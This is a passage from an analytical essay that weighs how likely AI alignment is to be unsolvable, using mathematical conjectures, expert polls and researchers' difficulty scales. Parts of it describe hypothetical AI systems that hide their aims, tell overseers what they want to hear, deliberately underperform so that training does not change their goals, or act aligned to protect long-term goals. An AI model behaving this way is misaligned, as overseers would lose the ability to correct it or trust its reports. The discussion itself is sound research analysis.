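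Better evidence comes from counting how many ways each even number splits into two primes, and comparing the count with a prediction.

1. Near a large number n, about one whole number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near ten million, that is about one in 16.
2. The primes have no other obvious pattern, so treat them as if someone had picked numbers at random at that rate. To make this more realistic, exclude multiples of 2, 3, 5 and other small numbers, and raise the rate for the remaining numbers to compensate.
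3. Work out how many pairs to expect for a given n. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p can't be a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. If n is not a multiple of 3, about half of all primes p leave an n − p that is a multiple of 3, and those pairs fail. So multiples of 3 should split in about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size.
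4. Compare the predictions with the actual counts. For 10,000,000, the random model predicts about 38,800 pairs, and there are 38,807.

The tables agree closely with the model wherever people have checked. Goldbach's conjecture only requires each even number to have at least one pair, which could easily hold for small numbers by luck. A precise prediction of the number of pairs could have failed in many more ways, so by Pólya's rule its success is much stronger evidence. The model also correctly predicts other things, such as how often two primes differ by 2.

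The number of pairs also grows with n. Beyond the range that computers have checked, the model predicts more than 10^15 pairs for every even number. For the conjecture to fail, some n would have to have no pairs at all. If the pairs arose independently, the probability of this for a single n would be below e^(−10^15). Small numbers are the most likely to break the rule, so it is reassuring that they are the ones already checked. An exception would be very surprising, and after centuries of study nobody has any idea what could explain one.

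Gowers uses the same reasoning on a mathematical version of the "grue" puzzle, the claim that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes but every other even number above 2 is. The claim fits every check anyone has made. Mathematicians reject it because it needs no miracle to be false, only for the primes to go on behaving as usual. This is also a reason to reject Arvan's hypothesis of a model that starts lying on an arbitrary date. It is not a reason to reject the hypothesis of a system that is hiding its aims, because such a system has a reason to change its behavior.

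### Polls on P versus NP

The most famous belief about the limits of computation is that P is not equal to NP. P contains the problems that computers can solve quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions they can check quickly. If P equalled NP, finding a solution would never be much harder than checking one. For instance, computers could quickly recover two large primes from their product, because they can quickly check the answer by multiplying.

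The failed search for fast methods is some evidence that P is not equal to NP, but Gowers quotes a better argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Researchers have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete and that thousands of others are in P. If a single problem turned out to be both, P would equal NP. This could have happened thousands of times, but it never has. Aaronson calls the gap between the two groups an "invisible fence".

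The boundary between problems with known fast methods and NP-complete problems can be surprisingly precise. In the problem 3-SAT, each condition involves three yes-or-no variables and fails for only one of their eight possible settings. Setting the variables at random therefore satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, and a fast method can match this. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-complete, even when all the conditions can be met together.

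In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Boaz Barak (2012) warns that refusing to take any view without a proof can be "too much skepticism". Most of his colleagues do take a view. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled theorists and others three times and reports the latest results in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019).

| Poll | Answers | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
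|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

Summaries of the last poll give different figures. Gasarch's announcement, *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (Gasarch, 2019), gives "about 80%", while *Guess Which Way?* (2024) gives 88%, which matches the counts in the poll.

Most of the rise from 61% to 88% seems to have come from the change in format rather than growing confidence. In 2002 people replied in their own words, and 22 of the 100 said they didn't know. The 2019 poll was an online form that offered yes or no. Among people who chose a side, the share hardly changed in 17 years (last column).

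Gasarch also reports that 99% of the experts in the 2019 poll, meaning people he knew to have thought seriously about the problem, chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. These figures can't both be exact. There were only 15 dissenters, and if one of them was an expert, 99% would require at least 67 experts. That would leave at most 57 others, 14 of them dissenters, which is at least about 25%, not 13%. The safest conclusion is that nearly all the experts agreed.

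The share of people who hold a belief doesn't show how confident each of them is. If 88% of people say P ≠ NP, each of them might be 60% sure or 99.9% sure. Computational Complexity (2018), a blog by Gasarch and Lance Fortnow, reports that the theorist Ryan Williams gave P = NP a 20% chance. Fortnow called that nearly 20 percentage points too high. Both have access to the same published evidence, so their disagreement shows how much these estimates depend on judgement.

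### What happened to these beliefs in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled many famous open problems within a few weeks, which gave mathematicians an unusual chance to check their beliefs against the answers.

Gowers had given the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly the primes are spaced, "at least a 90% chance" of being true. Computers had checked its first few trillion cases, and mathematicians had proved similar statements about related functions. The hypothesis would also have been false only if the primes had an unexplained bias. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved a more general version in November.

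Opinion on the Unique Games Conjecture was more divided. The conjecture implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than current methods do. OpenAI released a proof of it in October. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues did.

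Three widely held beliefs about the limits of algorithms turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no method can lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis is the same claim about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places. The exponential-time hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Anthropic refuted the first two and OpenAI refuted the third.

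| Question | What experts expected | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Probably yes | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
| Can 3SUM take fewer than about n² steps? | No | Yes, about n^1.9992 |
| Can all-pairs shortest paths take fewer than about n³ steps? | No | Yes, about n^2.9995 |
| Does 3-SAT always need exponential time? | Yes | No |
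| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | Many said 2 | 9/4 |

People had been too pessimistic about some algorithms, but many researchers were too optimistic about matrix multiplication. Its exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers thought it would eventually reach 2. OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4 in October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent.

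Gasarch jokes that he is "1-for-4" on his favourite hardness assumptions, because only Unique Games survived. If he had given each of the four a 90% chance, and the four were independent, the probability of three or more failing would have been under 0.4%. That looks like overconfidence, but the failures were not independent, since a new kind of searcher tackled all the problems in the same few weeks.

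The other reason is that, as with famous impossibility claims, false beliefs of this kind are easier to settle than true ones. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacks tools for proving strong limits on algorithms without unproven assumptions. Suppose researchers hold 20 hypotheses of this kind, each with 90% credence, and exactly 18 are true. If they can refute the false ones but can't prove the true ones, both hypotheses they settle will be false, although 90% was the right credence. This bias may be weakening. In November Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which says that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a certain function of a table of numbers. P versus NP itself is still open.

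Predictions of when someone would settle a question were less accurate than predictions of the answer. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls thinking in 2006 that someone would prove Unique Games by 2011. In January 2026 he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but one appeared that October. In the 2016 post, Fortnow wrote that he could not be fully confident in Unique Games or in a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. More than ten years later, an AI system refuted the stronger exponential-time hypothesis.

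### Why 78 counterexamples in 372 results is not an error rate

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers that fully or partly settled 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 of the results, or 21%, as counterexamples. That percentage is not a measure of how often experts' beliefs are wrong.

Mathematicians propose many conjectures that they do not firmly believe. Igor Pak's *What if they are all wrong?* (2020) describes conjectures ranging from famous and classical to speculative and far-fetched. Mathematicians also pose open problems as questions, with no preferred answer. A counterexample to a conjecture that nobody trusted does not show that experts were wrong.

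Experts can also be wrong by doubting a general statement that is later proved, and a count of counterexamples would miss these mistakes. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its bits if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. Aaronson says most researchers expected that it couldn't, but OpenAI's model proved that it can.

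The 372 problems are not a fair sample either. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so more than 90% remain unsettled. Here too, false conjectures may have been easier to settle. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 conjectures were false and 3,800 were true. If the model settled 39% of the false ones and 7.7% of the true ones, it would produce 78 refutations and about 293 proofs. About 21% of its results would then be refutations, even though only 5% of the conjectures were false.

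Measuring the error rate of expert belief would take a list of statements with the credence experts gave each one before it was settled. If the experts were well calibrated, about nine in ten of the statements they gave 90% credence should turn out true. Nobody seems to have kept such a list for the problems settled in 2026.

### Beliefs that no fast method exists

Like the 3SUM hypothesis, the claim that no method can align AI covers every possible method, so a single success would refute it. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano has based a starting probability for alignment on how such algorithm problems usually turn out. The failures of 2026 are therefore directly relevant, especially to the certified-system reading, under which nobody can both build a superhuman system and know that it is aligned.

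Two years before the refutations Gasarch wrote down why he believed these hypotheses, and he published the note unchanged in November 2026. He gave three reasons for the 3SUM hypothesis:

- Many people had looked for a faster method and failed.
- He had hoped for a theorem like the one behind NP-completeness, under which a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for a huge class of others, but there wasn't one. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to stand or fall with 3SUM.
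- It was his opinion.

His belief that P ≠ NP had the support of such a theorem, and he found that more compelling than the failed search.

The no-miracle principle explains the difference. A method that solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps is no miracle, because it doesn't contradict any pattern that mathematicians had noticed. They just hadn't found one before. If P equalled NP, the invisible fence would need an explanation, as would a bias in the primes if the Riemann hypothesis were false. In these few cases, beliefs that rested mostly on failed searches did badly, while those whose falsity would have required a miracle have survived so far. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight than it would have been to predict.

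A search can fail because it is the wrong kind of search, as another famous problem shows. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 with an arrangement of 1,581 points. In 2026 an OpenAI model raised it to 6 by combining an older idea about measuring coloured areas with a new one. Gasarch had assumed that the model searched for a bigger arrangement, but it needed none, as he explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026).

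The refutations were also narrow. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6% smaller than n², before counting overhead. Gasarch still thinks nobody can improve 3SUM much, and suggests n^1.5 as a new limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up some other famous problems in NP. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for 3-SAT. So an impossibility claim can be false as stated while a slightly weaker one remains plausible. Alignment could turn out the same way, with a certified superhuman system that is possible in principle but too slow or expensive for anyone to use.

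### What carries over to alignment

The most useful part of Gowers's account is asking what would need explaining if a claim were false. Interactive proofs let a weak checker verify the claims of a much more powerful prover, at least for questions with definite answers. This gives an explanation for one case of a weaker mind vouching for a stronger one, which people who think alignment is unsolvable tend to find miraculous.

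The existence reading, that no aligned superhuman system is possible, does worse on this test. If it were true, every possible design would have to fail, even a fast simulation of kind and wise people, and nobody has found a law that would explain this. If it is false, there is no coincidence to explain. This supports a low credence in the existence reading, but not zero, since people also didn't know why e^(π√163) is so close to an integer until they studied the right number theory.

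Other parts of mathematical practice don't transfer to alignment. P versus NP means the same thing to everyone who answers a poll, but two people who each give a 10% probability to "alignment is unsolvable" may interpret the claim differently or assume different levels of acceptable risk. Gowers's principle also applies only to natural statements, which contain few arbitrary choices. It is a poor fit for the claim that nobody can get the risk of catastrophe below one in a thousand, because that threshold is arbitrary.

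Alignment also lacks numerical evidence like that for Goldbach's conjecture, which has been checked for more than 10^18 even numbers. Nobody has a superhuman system to test. Experiments on weaker systems resemble checks of small numbers, but they are probably less reassuring. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture becomes less likely as numbers grow, whereas more capable systems are likely to be harder to check. As in the Goldbach tables, researchers could measure margins as well as successes. If a method prevents deception in five successively larger models, it matters whether the margin of success is growing or shrinking.

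A failed search for a method is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a method exists. After a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding the method if it existed, that probability should drop to about 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability should drop only to about 47%. Serious work on aligning superhuman systems is decades old at most, and no such system exists to practise on, so the failure so far is probably closer to the second case. The failure to find a faster 3SUM algorithm was misleading even though the search had a precise target and many skilled people.

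AI systems may soon search much harder for alignment methods than people have. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary computing per result, and that 42% of the results came with a computer-checked proof. In mathematics, a computer can try thousands of ideas and automatically identify the one that works. An alignment method has no such automatic check until someone can state precisely what it should achieve, so a search could find a working method without anyone knowing.

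## What probabilities have researchers given?

Nobody seems to have polled researchers on whether alignment is unsolvable, as William Gasarch has done three times for P versus NP. Paul Christiano has derived odds from how research problems of this kind usually turn out. Most other researchers describe scenarios, place alignment on a scale of difficulty, or give a probability of catastrophe, none of which is a probability of unsolvability. People who call alignment "impossible" rarely say which sense they mean.

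### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

- Optimistic: existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient, and a catastrophe from safety failures is very unlikely.
- Intermediate: a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", because people cannot control, or give values to, a system that is broadly more capable than they are.

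Anthropic presents the pessimistic scenario as an empirical fact about what people can do, not as a contradiction in the idea of an aligned system. This is closest to the certified-system reading, because a superhuman system with good values could still exist.

The document contains no probabilities. In an online discussion of it, an Anthropic employee declined to give official probabilities but wrote that staff views averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", since there was almost no empirical evidence either way. A uniform prior assigns equal probability to each possibility before any evidence is considered. The employee added that a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying.

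The 33% comes from dividing the probability equally among three categories. An equal division would give 20% to "impossible" on a scale with five labels and 10% to the top of a scale with ten levels. Researchers published a scale of each kind in the same year. Someone with no evidence could therefore report any of the three figures.

Evidence since 2023 has mostly been about whether current models behave well. Anthropic warned in the same document that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If today's models had an 80% chance of behaving well in the optimistic scenario and a 50% chance in each of the other two, starting probabilities of one third each would become 44% for the optimistic scenario and 28% for each of the others. The pessimistic scenario would still be as likely as the intermediate one.

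### Olah's scale

Also in 2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a diagram of a difficulty scale with five landmarks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Curves above the scale show how credence is spread along it in different views. The curve labelled "Anthropic" is highest between the steam engine and Apollo and has a second, smaller peak around "impossible". A uniform prior would be flat, so the two accounts of the company's views in 2023, both informal, don't quite match.

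A second peak at "impossible" makes sense if that is a different kind of hypothesis from "very hard". There are several arguments, good or bad, that no amount of work would be enough, but no particular argument that alignment would take a billion person-years.

People also disagree about what the landmarks measure. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026), Michael Dickens imagines someone in 1765 who must build a steam-powered vehicle and will die if it has a serious flaw. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle in 1769 without brakes, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Dickens concludes that even if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, AI could still kill everyone if developers get only one attempt. Some readers replied that Olah's label already implies a chance to learn from failures. Dickens took the scale to measure total effort,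 so that one could crudely relabel it in person-hours, with "impossible" infinitely far to the right.

### Martin's ten levels

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin ranked difficulty by which technique would be enough.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without badly chosen goals |
| 2–3 | Feedback from people, or from AI systems applying written principles |
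| 4–5 | Supervision that uses AI to check work people can't check alone |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a system's internals |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems generalise |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Martin gave no probabilities, but put the techniques in use in 2023 between levels 2 and 3. Martin's definition of level 10 is inconsistent. The table describes it as impossibility in principle, which is the existence reading, but the text describes the hardest cases as "probably impossible in practice, if not in principle", which also includes practical intractability.

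The answer also depends on how capable a system people need to align. Martin distinguishes a technique that works on systems of any ability from one that works on a system just strong enough to reduce the danger, for example by doing alignment research. Two people who agree that no technique works on systems of every ability could still choose different levels on his difficulty scale, such as 10 and 5.

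A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), describes what to expect at each level. At levels 1 to 3, systems make mistakes that developers can notice and patch, such as an automated research program trying to get around limits on its computing time. At level 4 or 5, a system is honest when someone can check its answers, but if asked whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit, it gives the answer its overseers would like because nobody can verify it yet. At level 6, it also avoids that lie, since the truth will come out eventually, and waits for a chance to pursue its own goal safely. At level 7, it deliberately performs badly in ways that stop training from changing its goal.

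From level 8 upwards, people can't learn anything about aligning stronger systems from success with weaker ones. Good results on today's models are therefore compatible with both level 2 and level 10, so the scale is a poor guide to whether alignment is unsolvable.

### What Hubinger thinks is still open

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic used Olah's scale in November 2025. He gave no figure for "impossible", but described his view as close to the Anthropic curve. He wrote that if alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, the problem would fall at the trivial or steam-engine end of the scale, and he would not expect failure. He thought an Apollo level of difficulty was still very possible, because researchers had seen little evidence against it. He was "somewhat skeptical" of a P versus NP level, though he thought the problem might come close to it.

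His main reason is that researchers have so far met only easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read what current models do and judge whether it is acceptable, but they would lose that check with a system smarter than they are. Misaligned models had also been easy to catch, since they tended to write down their bad intentions and treated invented scenarios as real.

He is most worried about training on long tasks. Developers have a commercial reason to train systems to do things like run a company, and this training rewards gathering resources and influence. Enough of it may produce a system with long-term goals of its own. Such a system would have a reason to act aligned so that training doesn't change those goals. Training would then stop correcting it, because its behaviour would already get the highest score.

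At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. He gave 10–15% to training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 5–10% to misalignment from basic training on text, which he had lowered to 1–5% by late 2025. Each figure is the chance that something goes badly wrong in a particular way, not the chance that no solution exists. Hubinger also gives a reason to doubt the certified-system reading. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned, but it is not clearly better at keeping thoughts of deception out of its internal activity, so inspecting that activity won't necessarily get harder as models improve.

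### Counting person-years

Roger Dearnaley tried to quantify Olah's landmarks in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (early 2026) by asking AI models to estimate the work behind each one.

| Project | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
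| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

Dearnaley then compared alignment with the finished projects at the point when they had received as much work. Steam-engine safety reached that point between about 1870 and 1900, when the outline of a solution was visible or the job was nearly done. Rocketry reached it between 1945 and 1954, before anyone was running a programme to put people into space. He judged that alignment was less advanced than steam-engine safety had been at that point but more advanced than rocketry, and concluded that it is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo. His gut feeling was that about 10% of the work was done, which would put the total at 36,000 to 270,000 person-years.

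The estimates are weak because they varied widely between models given the same task and data. ChatGPT's higher range for alignment work was 12,000–26,000 person-years, and one of Claude's was 5,300–8,700. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference, so he combined the lowest and highest figures from all the attempts.

The steam-engine figure includes 10,000–20,000 person-years by boiler inspectors, but its note says there were 500 to 1,500 inspectors for 45 years, which comes to 22,500–67,500. He doesn't mention this discrepancy. If we leave the inspectors out because most of their work was routine, the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years. Alignment researchers may already have put in more than that, so a comparison limited to research would make alignment look harder relative to the steam engine.

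P versus NP doesn't fit a scale of effort, because Dearnaley guesses it needs 6,000 to 60,000 person-years of work in total, far less than Apollo. He says that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that more money and people can't easily produce. Placing alignment there requires believing that most current work won't carry over to superhuman systems, and that the missing piece is an abstract advance hardly anyone is working on. He finds this implausible because safety in most fields, such as aviation, comes from many layers of precautions, but he doesn't rule it out.

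The landmark has also become harder to use since AI systems settled many famous problems in the autumn of 2026, because a problem that needs a rare new idea no longer necessarily takes decades to solve.

Estimates like these also can't measure the chance that alignment is unsolvable in principle, because calling a job 10% done assumes that it can be finished. Dearnaley's figures reflect how hard he thinks alignment is if a solution exists, and he gives no separate probability that none does.

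### Statements from 2026

In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever and that alignment increasingly looked solvable. His main evidence was automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another model judges the result. Scores improved a lot between Anthropic's May and November 2025 models, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

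Leike still called the superhuman case unsolved, because many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does. His plan is to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it. He argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, this AI could too. The argument assumes that a solution exists, so it isn't evidence that one does. If no solution exists, the automated researcher would also fail, though it might find out why sooner.

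Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) made a similar assessment in March, saying that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. By September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more worried. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thought a satisfactory theory of how models generalise was unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. But he wrote that the growing difficulty of monitoring models' written reasoning was not necessarily insurmountable, and he never called alignment unsolvable.

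The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is at the optimistic end. He left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026). He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. If he is wrong about that, he has much less reason for optimism, but alignment could still be solvable.

At the other end, Yampolskiy argued in a 2022 paper that a superintelligence almost certainly cannot meet his standard of 100% safety. Yao argued in 2025 that meeting it is impossible, but his argument is flawed.

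Remmelt Ellen also suspects that long-term safety is impossible, but isn't certain of it. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen objects to confidence that it is possible, citing David Hilbert, who declared "We must know. We will know!" about the foundations of mathematics after Kurt Gödel had found the theorem that defeated Hilbert's programme.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

Researchers give probabilities for AI catastrophe much more readily than for alignment being unsolvable in principle. The publication Transformer reports several. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI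 safety organisation, thinks that political will, international coordination and heavy investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

People can expect a catastrophe without thinking that alignment is unsolvable. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Arbital's older page *Difficulty of AI alignment* says the problem should have a straightforward solution in principle, but with a worrying chance that people get it wrong on the way. Dickens gives a 10% chance of extinction even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

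Someone who thinks alignment is more likely to be unsolvable can also be less worried about catastrophe. Suppose one person gives unsolvability a 2% chance and thinks companies are careless. They put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if alignment is unsolvable and 24% if it isn't, for a total of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.24, or about 25%. Another person gives unsolvability a 50% chance but trusts governments to stop development if alignment proves unsolvable. They put the chance of catastrophe at 8% in that case and 2% otherwise, for a total of 5%.

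Under strong assumptions, an estimate of the probability of catastrophe can put an upper limit on the probability that alignment is unsolvable. If Dalrymple were sure that someone will build superhuman systems, and that this would cause extinction if alignment were unsolvable, he could not consistently give unsolvability more than 8%. Few people would accept both assumptions, and the second is doubtful if solving alignment means being able to certify a system, because a system that nobody can certify might still turn out well.

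### Forecasting questions

No survey or forecasting question seems to ask for the probability that alignment is unsolvable in principle. Several come close.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, the question *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* stood in September 2025 at 56% for Anthropic endorsing its intermediate scenario, 11% for the optimistic one, 4% for the pessimistic one, and 29% for no clear statement before 2030. Users had bet very little on it. The 4% is a forecast of what Anthropic will announce, not whether alignment is unsolvable. A statement would count only if it expressed more than about 80% confidence, so an announcement that alignment had a 50% chance of being unsolvable would not qualify.

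A Manifold poll, *How difficult do you think is AI alignment compared to other problems*, offered answers from "much easier" to "substantially harder" than other problems in AI, but not "impossible". Another Manifold question, on whether alignment is computable, has stood at 53%. That number is hard to interpret, because Rice's theorem already shows that no method can judge alignment for every program, but the theorem does not apply to judging a single system.

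On the forecasting site Metaculus, 218 people put a 1% chance on OpenAI announcing by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. Someone certain that a solution exists could give the same forecast, because the question covers only whether one company will announce a solution by that date.

### Why an average would mean nothing

These are the main statements about difficulty or unsolvability, with the claim that each one fits best.

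| Who | When | Weight on "unsolvable" | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 2022 | Near certainty | Existence reading, with 100% safety as the standard |
| Anthropic staff | 2023 | About a third, on average | Certified-system reading |
| Olah's "Anthropic" curve | 2023 | A second, smaller peak | Not specified |
| Martin | 2023 | No figure | Existence reading or practical intractability |
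| Yao | 2025 | Certainty | Mostly the universal reading and perfect safety |
| Hubinger | November 2025 | No figure; sceptical of a P versus NP level | Practical intractability |
| Dearnaley | Early 2026 | No figure; probably easier than Apollo | Practical intractability |
| Leike | January 2026 | No figure; "increasingly looks solvable" | Practical intractability |

One person could reasonably hold very different credences in the three readings. They might give the existence reading 1%, the certified-system reading 15%, and the universal reading nearly 100%, since theorems already rule out a method that judges every possible system. The average, about 39%, isn't their credence in any of the readings. Averaging different people's estimates has the same problem if each person had a different reading in mind.

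Each stronger reading implies the weaker ones, so a consistent researcher can't give a stronger reading a higher probability than a weaker one. If one researcher gives 30% to the certified-system reading and another gives 5% to the stronger existence reading, they may not disagree.

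## How can a probability of unsolvability be worked out?

The usual way to estimate the probability that alignment is unsolvable is to choose a prior and revise it as evidence comes in. The main evidence so far is that nobody has solved alignment or proved that it can't be solved.

The method suits the certified-system reading best because people would notice a success. The existence reading is harder to test this way because an aligned system could go unrecognised. The calculations below use the certified-system reading unless otherwise stated.

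### A prior from other hard problems

Paul Christiano, who now runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, described a prior for how hard problems are in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019). He imagined generating algorithm problems at random, many of which would be impossible. Of the possible ones, many would take a year of effort, and many of the rest would take ten or a hundred years. Few would have a solution that takes a huge amount of work. He thought factoring large numbers was unusual because people have worked on it for a very long time and keep finding slightly better methods.

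Christiano gave no percentages, but made-up ones show what his description implies. Suppose that of 1,000 random problems, 400 are impossible, 300 take up to a year to solve, 240 take between one and a hundred years, and 60 take longer. The chance that a problem is impossible starts at 40%. After a year of failure, the 300 quickest are ruled out, and the chance rises to 400/700, or 57%. After a hundred years it is 400/460, or 87%. If most solvable problems are easy, a problem that remains unsolved after serious work is probably impossible.

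Yet Christiano doesn't draw that conclusion about alignment. He says many problems seem hopeless after a few attempts, but people then solve them in about ten years. This fits his prior if nobody has yet worked for long on one fixed, precise version of alignment. He also thinks messy problems are less likely than clean ones to be impossible, but more likely to need a great deal of work. If alignment turns out to be really hard, he thinks the most likely reason is that all the clean versions are impossible and people have to deal with a messy one.

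Rohin Shah, who wrote up the interview for the Alignment Newsletter, accepts the prior for clean problems but doubts that alignment is one of them. Nobody has formally stated the alignment problem without relying on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". Shah concludes that alignment may take longer to solve. A prior for alignment should therefore give less weight to impossibility, and more to a very long solution time, than a prior for random algorithm problems.

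Famous mathematical conjectures took much longer to resolve than Christiano's random problems. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates a half-life of 117 years for conjectures listed on Wikipedia. At that rate, 94% are still open after ten years and 62% after eighty. The sample is biased because conjectures resolved within a week seldom become famous, and the data end in 2020, before AI systems began resolving such problems in large numbers. One of these was Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, an OpenAI model disproved it by finding better arrangements than most mathematicians believed possible, so the failure to find one for eighty years did not mean that none existed.

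Another of Christiano's estimates limits how high a prior on unsolvability can go. In 2019 he saw at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve AI safety on paper before building dangerous systems. Anyone who agrees can't give unsolvability more than two thirds. He was considering only whether an AI is trying to do what people want, not whether the AIs it later builds will be. He also called all his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

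In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Someone who accepts this guess, and thinks existing methods would fail by that stage if alignment were unsolvable, can't put the probability of unsolvability above 30%. Their estimate should probably be lower, because Christiano thinks people have a good chance of finding another approach if existing ones fail.

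Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* assigns a prior to a similar claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. He used 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one, and says he set both by intuition. The example below starts from 20%.

### Updating on failure

Let u be the prior probability that alignment is unsolvable. Let F(z) be the probability that people would have solved it by now, after z person-years of work, if it is solvable. If nobody has solved it, the new probability that it is unsolvable is

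u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − F(z)))

To see why, imagine 1,000 problems about which people know as little as they do about alignment. If u is 20%, 200 of them are unsolvable and 800 are solvable. If F(z) is 25%, people have solved 200 of the 800 solvable ones. That leaves 800 unsolved problems, 600 solvable and 200 unsolvable, so an unsolved problem has a 200/800, or 25%, chance of being unsolvable.

The 25% for F(z) comes from a simple model of difficulty. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests that when people don't know roughly how much work a problem needs, each doubling of the total effort should have about the same chance of solving it. Suppose a solution needs somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000,000 person-years, a range of four tenfold steps. If people have put in 10,000 person-years, they have covered one of the four steps, or 25% of the range.

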